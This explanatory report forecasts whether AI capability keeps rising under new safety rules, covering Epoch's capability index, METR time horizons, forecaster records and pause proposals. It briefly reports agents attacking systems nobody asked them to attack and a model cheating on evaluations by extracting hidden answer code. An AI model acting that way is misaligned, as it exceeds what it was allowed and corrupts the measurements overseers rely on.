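# Will AI Capabilities Keep Advancing Rapidly Under New Guardrails and Safety Rules?

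## What is being forecast, and what kinds of rules could affect it

Will artificial intelligence (AI) keep improving rapidly if governments and companies adopt new safety rules? The question became urgent in the autumn of 2026. That September, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, Democratic victories in the US midterm elections opened the way to new attempts at legislation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

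An answer is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if a stated event occurs, such as a law passing. The probability that the law passes is a separate question. Because AI laws are few and recent, forecasters also use base rates, which are how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases.

### Capability, release and adoption

A rule can slow capability gains inside laboratories, the release of models, or their adoption by businesses and the public. This forecast is about capability gains inside laboratories, particularly in frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

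One of these speeds can slow without the others. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Only the training delay directly holds back what the company can build. Adoption could continue even if development stopped. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* disputes the common picture of a slowdown as shutting AI off, noting that people could keep using ChatGPT as they do today if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow.

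Restricting release can slow development. A laboratory that cannot sell its newest model has less money for the next one, and its rivals lose a source for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But release rules can also mislead outside observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have internal models more powerful than any the public has seen. Under strict release rules, public test scores could flatten while progress inside the laboratories continued as before.

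Progress can be slower than it would have been without a rule and still be fast. Amodei asks for a slower pace and adds that "progress will still seem fast". Judging whether progress is fast requires only a measure and a standard, but judging whether a rule slowed it requires a comparison with a world without the rule, which nobody can observe.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability. One benchmark cannot serve for long, because models soon score near 100% on it. The index joins 41 of them, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models have taken several. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

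expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Because slopes differ, a single benchmark can give a false impression of pace. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but as a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

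Scores are useful for comparing models and for tracking changes in how fast the frontier rises, but a score of 150 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI estimated the frontier's rate of increase by fitting a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. That period starts with OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier non-reasoning models. These estimates depend somewhat on the dates chosen. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break at April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

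The index shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train towards particular tests, and a model that excels in one specialty may score low overall, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that benchmarks neglect many economically valuable kinds of work. The index is also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, the last model in the fitted trend, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress, so a rule that delayed the field by two months would be very hard to detect in one model's score.

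### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

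A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since it usually finishes much sooner. The horizon also does not apply to every kind of two-hour task. According to one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer.

The more serious problem is that the measure works poorly at the top of its range, where forecasts about frontier models need it most. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it introduced in January 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. *On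 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring for forecasts of pace, but only on tasks like METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from usage data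 at OpenAI and Google that horizons are far shorter in real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR has partly addressed this criticism. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both measures work best for tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on those tasks may be faster than progress in judgment.

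### The inputs to progress

A rule slows capability growth by restricting something that produces it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat capability as depending on the product A × C. C is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. They estimate that algorithmic progress, the growth in A, is about 3.5-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by that factor each year.

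Better methods have to come from somewhere. In an extended version of the model, they come from experimental compute, E, and research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−s) × L^s)^λ

The exponent s is labour's share in research, λ sets the returns to research effort, and a positive β means ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The main version of the model leaves out L because it assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. Much of the disagreement about rules is over whether that assumption is right, since a limit on computing power has the greatest effect if it is.

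A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows algorithmic progress in isolation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 volunteers have cut the training time on standardized hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each one-percent gain took around 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 per run, the best two improved an already highly tuned version by about 1% and 1.5%.

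AI assistance belongs under L, but unlike human labour, it grows with the capability of the models. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build more capable AI, and in "full" RSI no human takes part. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated in its November study of Anthropic that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the gain to AI assistance.

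### A working test of "rapid"

In this report, progress counts as rapid if the ECI frontier rises by at least 7 points a year, half its pace of roughly 14 points a year since September 2024.

If a rule made each year's progress take 15 months, the rate would fall by a fifth, from 14 points a year to about 11, which is still rapid. A rule would have to make each year's progress take more than two years to push the rate below the floor of 7 points a year. That floor is high enough to exclude the period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, when the rate was 6 points a year. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 7 points a year means one every eight or nine months.

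The baseline describes past progress, and the pace without new rules could be higher. If AI assistance would have raised the pace to 28 points a year, rules that cut it in half would leave it at 14. In that case, the rules would have slowed progress drastically, but it would still be rapid.

A single delay is different from a lasting slowdown. If progress halted for six months and then resumed at its old pace, the gain would be 7 points in the first year but would average about 12 points a year over four years. The average would be higher if the halt created a compute overhang, meaning unused computing capacity or untried methods that build up during a pause and allow a jump when it ends. The test is therefore more useful over several years than over one. Chance alone can also obscure the trend in a single year, since Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the score of a record-setting model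 at the end of 2026 runs from about 166 to 176.

### Kinds of rule

Rules may be laws or companies' own commitments. The table orders them by what they affect, from information about a model to the right to build it.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | How it could reach the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report training runs, test results or incidents | Uses some staff time and leaves computing alone |
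| Testing and audit | Outsiders examine models and safety practices | Uses researchers' time and may hold up work when they find a fault |
| Release approval | An authority must agree before a model goes on sale | Reduces the revenue that pays for computing |
| Waiting period | For a set time after training, a new model may not be used to improve later models | Withholds the newest AI assistance from research |
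| Capability threshold | At a stated level of ability, further training or use stops until developers meet safety conditions | Blocks training beyond that level, however much computing a company owns |
| Compute limit | A legal or physical cap applies to computing power for training or research | Shrinks training runs, experiments or both |
| Ban | Development of a class of models stops | Withdraws every input from that work |

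Rules can use the same technical quantity in very different ways. Several laws and proposals have used a training compute threshold to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this approach as a way to spare smaller developers. Such a threshold triggers duties without imposing a cap. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes a similar distinction for a possible agreement between the United States and China, in which a duty to declare large training runs would give each side warning while both continued to build.

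Waiting periods delay the use of new models in AI research but don't pause the research itself. Anthropic keeps each new frontier-advancing model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei has proposed a legally required period of 60 to 90 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the slowdown depends on how much more useful the new model is than the old one. It is small when models improve gradually and large when one improves sharply.

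The difficulty with capability thresholds is measuring capability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named no figure. The writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier at all. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports his objection, since a threshold set at a 50-hour time horizon would have either blocked the model or allowed it, depending on how the evaluators scored its cheating.

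Several of these rules could serve the aim of "pacing", the word most used in the 2026 debate. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a version of pacing that would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

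## The view that progress will stay rapid under new rules

On one view, the rules governments are likely to adopt will make little difference to the pace of AI progress. Capability has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and forecasters who expected less have mostly been wrong. Companies also earn so much from better models that they have good reason to pay for compliance and continue. The floor of 7 points a year also favours this view because it is only half the recent pace. But most of the evidence comes from general forecasts of AI progress that didn't consider a particular law.

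### The trend and its errors

The ECI frontier reached 174 in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The record has passed between laboratories 12 times since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, according to the website Globaia. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also found several laboratories close together at the frontier. When rivals are that close, a delay at one company need not delay the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark takes the index's graph as a reason to think AI systems will probably improve much faster than people expect.

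Extrapolating the index is simple. Epoch AI's fitted line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and climbs about 14.2 points a year. By 12 November 2026, 2.17 years later, it reaches

137.3 + 14.2 × 2.17 ≈ 168

To estimate how wrong the line might be, Epoch AI refits it 500 times on resampled capability scores, then adds the usual scatter of record-setting models around it. This gives a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for that date. Claude Fable 5.2 landed at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the line.

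That is a much larger miss than any in the period Epoch AI used to fit the line, when all 13 record-setting models fell within about 2 points of it. Part of the gap may come from a change in the scale. Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November (*Our latest work*), but the line is based on scores from 1 September. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, against 126 in the September data, so older scores may have changed too. Progress at the frontier also comes in steps, so it can appear to stop for a few months. No new model beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 13 August 2026, the date of the last release in the September data.

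The interval accounts for noise around the line but not for changes in its slope, which have caused far larger errors. Extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models would have given a score of about 146 for November 2026. That is 28 points too low, because reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement. This error supports the optimistic view, since progress was faster than the line implied. But extending a line would also miss the slowdown if a new law halved the rate.

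METR's time horizons have also grown quickly, but the latest values are hard to interpret. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold each year (METR, 2026). Epoch AI found that growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. Globaia now gives a doubling time of 4 months.

A METR researcher's forecast illustrates the difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, the researcher predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, but the researcher raised the estimate in case growth had sped up. A month later, the researcher's software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. It is still unclear whether they were, because the horizon of GPT-5.6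 Sol, released seven and a half months after Opus 4.5, depends on how one scores its cheating. The lower estimate implies a doubling time of six to seven months since Opus 4.5, and the higher one implies less than six weeks.

Better measurements will be hard to get. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the benchmark can easily go beyond its longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Long-range forecasts extend far beyond that length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated capability to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. Even assuming the trend continues, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

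Several trends that agree would be stronger evidence than any one of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends comparing independent trends, including growth in computing power, benchmark scores and task length. But these trends are less independent than they look. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the available data. It found that revised benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many observations came from a few sources. Few records linked a system's capability to the resources that went into it. This last gap matters most for forecasts about rules, because a regulator would act on the resources.

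Those resources are still growing fast. According to Globaia, computing power is growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip supply has kept pace in at least one part of the market. The computing power of the AI processors that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. This growth supports the trend as long as companies remain free to buy and use the chips. There is a separate dispute over how much progress would suffer if they were not.

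### What forecasters expected and what happened

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well.

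Some of the forecasts come from Todd's answers as a member of LEAP, a forecasting panel whose questions also went to experts, superforecasters and the public. Others come from surveys and published scenarios.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
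| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
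| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most, yet models came within three points of his 2030 FrontierMath forecast of 97% more than three years early. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

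Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Under the ECI equation, a low benchmark score can rise quickly even when capability grows at a steady pace. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21. If capability rises by 14 points a year, the expected score is about 28% after one year and 88% after two. A forecaster who saw 2% and expected 5% would be badly wrong. Some of the surprises in the table may therefore reflect a misreading of benchmarks rather than faster progress in AI.

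The misses also share causes, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A single mistake, expecting a return to the slower trend, would have made forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons all too low. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median estimate for the revenue of frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. He also reports that events overall moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, even though the scenario's revenue figure was low. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

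Performance on benchmarks can also improve faster than performance in ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Todd's scoring is good evidence that people underestimated gains on measurable tasks, but weaker evidence that they underestimated AI's overall usefulness.

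For a forecast about rules, the form of the questions matters as much as the answers. The questions that Todd describes name a measure and a date, and say nothing about what governments would do. The METR researcher's forecast of 24 hours and the extrapolation to 2028 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* have the same form. An unconditional forecast of this kind averages over whatever policies the forecaster thinks possible:

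P(rapid) = P(rapid | strict rules) × P(strict rules) + P(rapid | no strict rules) × P(no strict rules)

A confident forecast of rapid progress may rest entirely on the belief that strict rules are unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives strict rules a 10% chance and rapid progress a 90% chance overall. The forecaster could be certain that strict rules would end rapid progress and that it will continue without them. The same figures also fit a belief that strict rules would make no difference.

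### Why companies might absorb the cost of rules

The argument from incentives is that a company that stops improving its models risks losing customers to a rival within weeks, so it will look for ways to comply with new rules and keep improving them. Events in November 2026 illustrate this pressure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model performance. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at prices 20% below its predecessor's. By OpenAI's figures, the model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

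Companies have also kept up this pace while doing some safety work. Three outside organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use for cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers. If a law required outside testing or restricted the sale of dangerous capabilities, these companies would already know how to comply without giving up sales to ordinary customers.

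Growth in spending makes such costs easier to bear. Suppose a rule forced a company to move a tenth of its computing budget from research to safety testing. If the budget quadruples each year, the remaining nine-tenths would match the old total in about four weeks. If the rule took half the budget, recovery would take six months. Either rule would delay research once without slowing its later growth, assuming that the budget keeps growing at that rate and the rule takes a fixed share of it.

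The first assumption depends partly on investors, whose enthusiasm may not last. They had expected Anthropic's stock market debut in November to lift the markets, but Wall Street had one of its worst weeks in recent times, according to NPR's *Democrats win House by largest margin in 50 years* (2026). NPR also reports growing concern about a bubble. In a survey by the National Association for Business Economics, one in five firms reported measurable and widespread productivity gains from AI, and about half reported gains that were not widespread. If investment fell, a cost that companies could easily absorb during a boom might force them to cut research. Progress could also slow for financial reasons just as a rule took effect, and people might then blame the rule.

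Rivalry strongly discourages a company from slowing down alone, but a law that binds every major competitor equally removes much of that pressure, because no company falls behind by obeying. Some companies might welcome the chance to spend less on the race. The incentive argument is therefore more convincing about voluntary promises than about a law that covers the whole industry, unless competitors abroad or otherwise outside the law's reach can take the lead. Voluntary restraint is still possible, though. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in the same month as its stock market debut.

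### From light rules to heavy ones

The trend is weakest as evidence about rules much stricter than those in force when it formed. Epoch AI fitted its line to models that companies built under light regulation, with no period of strict limits on development for comparison. In June 2026, the White House abruptly took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline through export controls, as Zvi describes in *AI #173*. But that order affected the use of finished models, so it provides little evidence about a rule that would stop a company from training the next one.

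The record of forecasters has a similar limit, because predicting capability and predicting its consequences are different skills. Hanania argues this about the economy in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. Hanania thinks people who expected AI to improve very quickly were clearly right, but finds it puzzling that growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life have not followed. The effects of policy may be even harder to predict, because a forecaster can check a predicted FrontierMath score against the real one but gets no such clear feedback on a predicted policy effect.

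People who expect rapid progress to continue reasonably point out that forecasters have often expected something to slow AI down, and that allowing for unspecified obstacles has made their predictions worse. Todd's forecasts, for example, were less accurate when he gave weight to a return to the old trend. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks to the growth of AI training through 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. Anyone who claims that a new rule will slow progress when other obstacles have not should therefore explain which input it would restrict, and by how much.

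They can also argue that progress has room to slow. From Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the frontier score rose from 162.5 to 174, or about 27 points a year. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two scores. But if even half of the apparent acceleration is real, the current pace is about 20 points a year, and a rule would have to cut it by nearly two-thirds to bring it below 7.

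This reply works well against rules that add a cost or a short delay, since growing budgets and rapid improvement can make up for both. It is weaker against a compute limit, because a company at the cap could double its revenue and still be unable to run a larger training job. Further progress would have to come from better methods. A capability threshold could be stricter still, because better methods would only bring the company to the threshold sooner.

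## The view that strict rules would slow progress sharply

Some people who fear a sharp slowdown in AI, and others who want one, expect strict rules to cause it. Those who fear it include Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia; President Trump; and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. Those who want it include the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; Senator Bernie Sanders; and a group of academics led from Berkeley.

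### The case against strict rules

Huang told the Dreamforce conference in September 2026 that the industry needed no new laws and should run as fast as it can (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). According to a Russian-language account, *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026), he called safety an engineering problem. He argued that companies already have test environments and commercial reasons to use them, and that a company that doubts its product should hold it back. Trump made a legal version of this argument the same month, saying that US law already bans companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

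Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that liability for a damaging cyberattack already gives them good reason to do so. But he opposes a government approval process and the suspension of antitrust law to let companies agree on a pace.

Opponents of strict rules argue that having to comply with many laws at once could slow progress. In FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*, from June 2025, Sacks cited a claim that 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and doubted that the United States would have dominated the internet if it had regulated it that way. Uncertainty could also discourage investment. Swanson, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, expects US firms to invest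 more than $6 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years and warns that a bureaucratic approach to safety could put trillions of that at risk. Data centre investors have to consider the rules they expect as well as current ones, so even a bill that never passes could reduce spending. So far, though, spending on computing has grown very quickly while legislators have debated these bills.

Approval queues threaten progress more directly. In June 2026 Sacks warned against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If each review takes three months and companies keep training in the meantime, customers get every model three months late, but the interval between models stays the same and the only harm to research is the lost sales. A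 queue slows development far more if companies need approval before they train a model or use it in their own research, or if reviews take longer with each generation.

Rules could also protect the current leaders from competition. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone. If competition drives progress, a regulated duopoly might advance more slowly. Sacks thinks the duopoly already exists, although a Google model led one independent index as recently as November.

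The last fear is that the United States will lose its lead to China. In June 2026, Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and said that every month counted. But a country can lose its lead while AI still advances rapidly. A six-month halt, for example, might erase most of the lead Sacks describes and still leave progress rapid over several years. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that a US slowdown would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

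A treaty could in principle slow both countries, but opponents think it would probably slow only those that obeyed it. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement on AI.

### AI 2040: Plan A

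The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

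*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, explains that the process begins with a shorter stop, in which each country declares its computing power and the whole world pauses new training runs while governments negotiate. Inspectors then have to find the chips. Most are in giant data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and inspectors can trace most of the others through manufacturers' sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, gives the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can monitor what the other is doing. Auditors at the chip factories make sure new chips go there too. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

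Training then resumes. Companies must publish their research methods, though not the finished models, and no model may exceed a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. The governments raise the ceiling quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at AI that outperforms top human experts. They use that AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. If that work isn't finished by 2040, the pause can continue.

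Despite the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". By the 7-point test, the climb in the early 2030s might well count as rapid, but the five-year pause would not.

The authors considered a longer halt, which they call Plan S, but rejected it because they think even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade and set off another race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disagrees and calls a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover.

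A five-year pause may already be too long. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a country that cheats late can advance faster than one that cheats early. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but less than six months if it starts two years in. The other side then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, still far short of five years. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are an illustration rather than a forecast.

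Plan A's remedy is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, leaving each country's centres within reach of the other's army. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep its rival from seizing them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that many of the verification systems the plan needs do not exist yet, which the project concedes in its own assessment.

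Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would pause development at once. A longer-term version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check compliance.

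### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The regulator, a cabinet-level agency, would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

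The effect on progress would depend partly on the length of the pause, which has no end date. If the agency took two years to set up and progress then resumed at its old pace, the frontier would gain 28 points in four years, an average of exactly 7 a year. A longer delay would push the average below the floor of 7 unless progress caught up afterwards.

The other is the definition of superintelligence. It covers systems that could overthrow the government or disempower humanity, but also any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read broadly, that could include models already on sale, while a narrow reading would allow much more development once the pause ended. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Casar had not released the bill's full text when they announced it.

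### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause of about ten years, during which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

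During inference, a chip passes a user's question through a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without changing them. Training also requires calculating how each weight contributed to the model's errors and adjusting it, repeatedly, across many chips that exchange results. Inference-only chips restrict operations that training needs, so even a huge number of them would be of little use for building a new model. Designers could also make the chips run only approved models.

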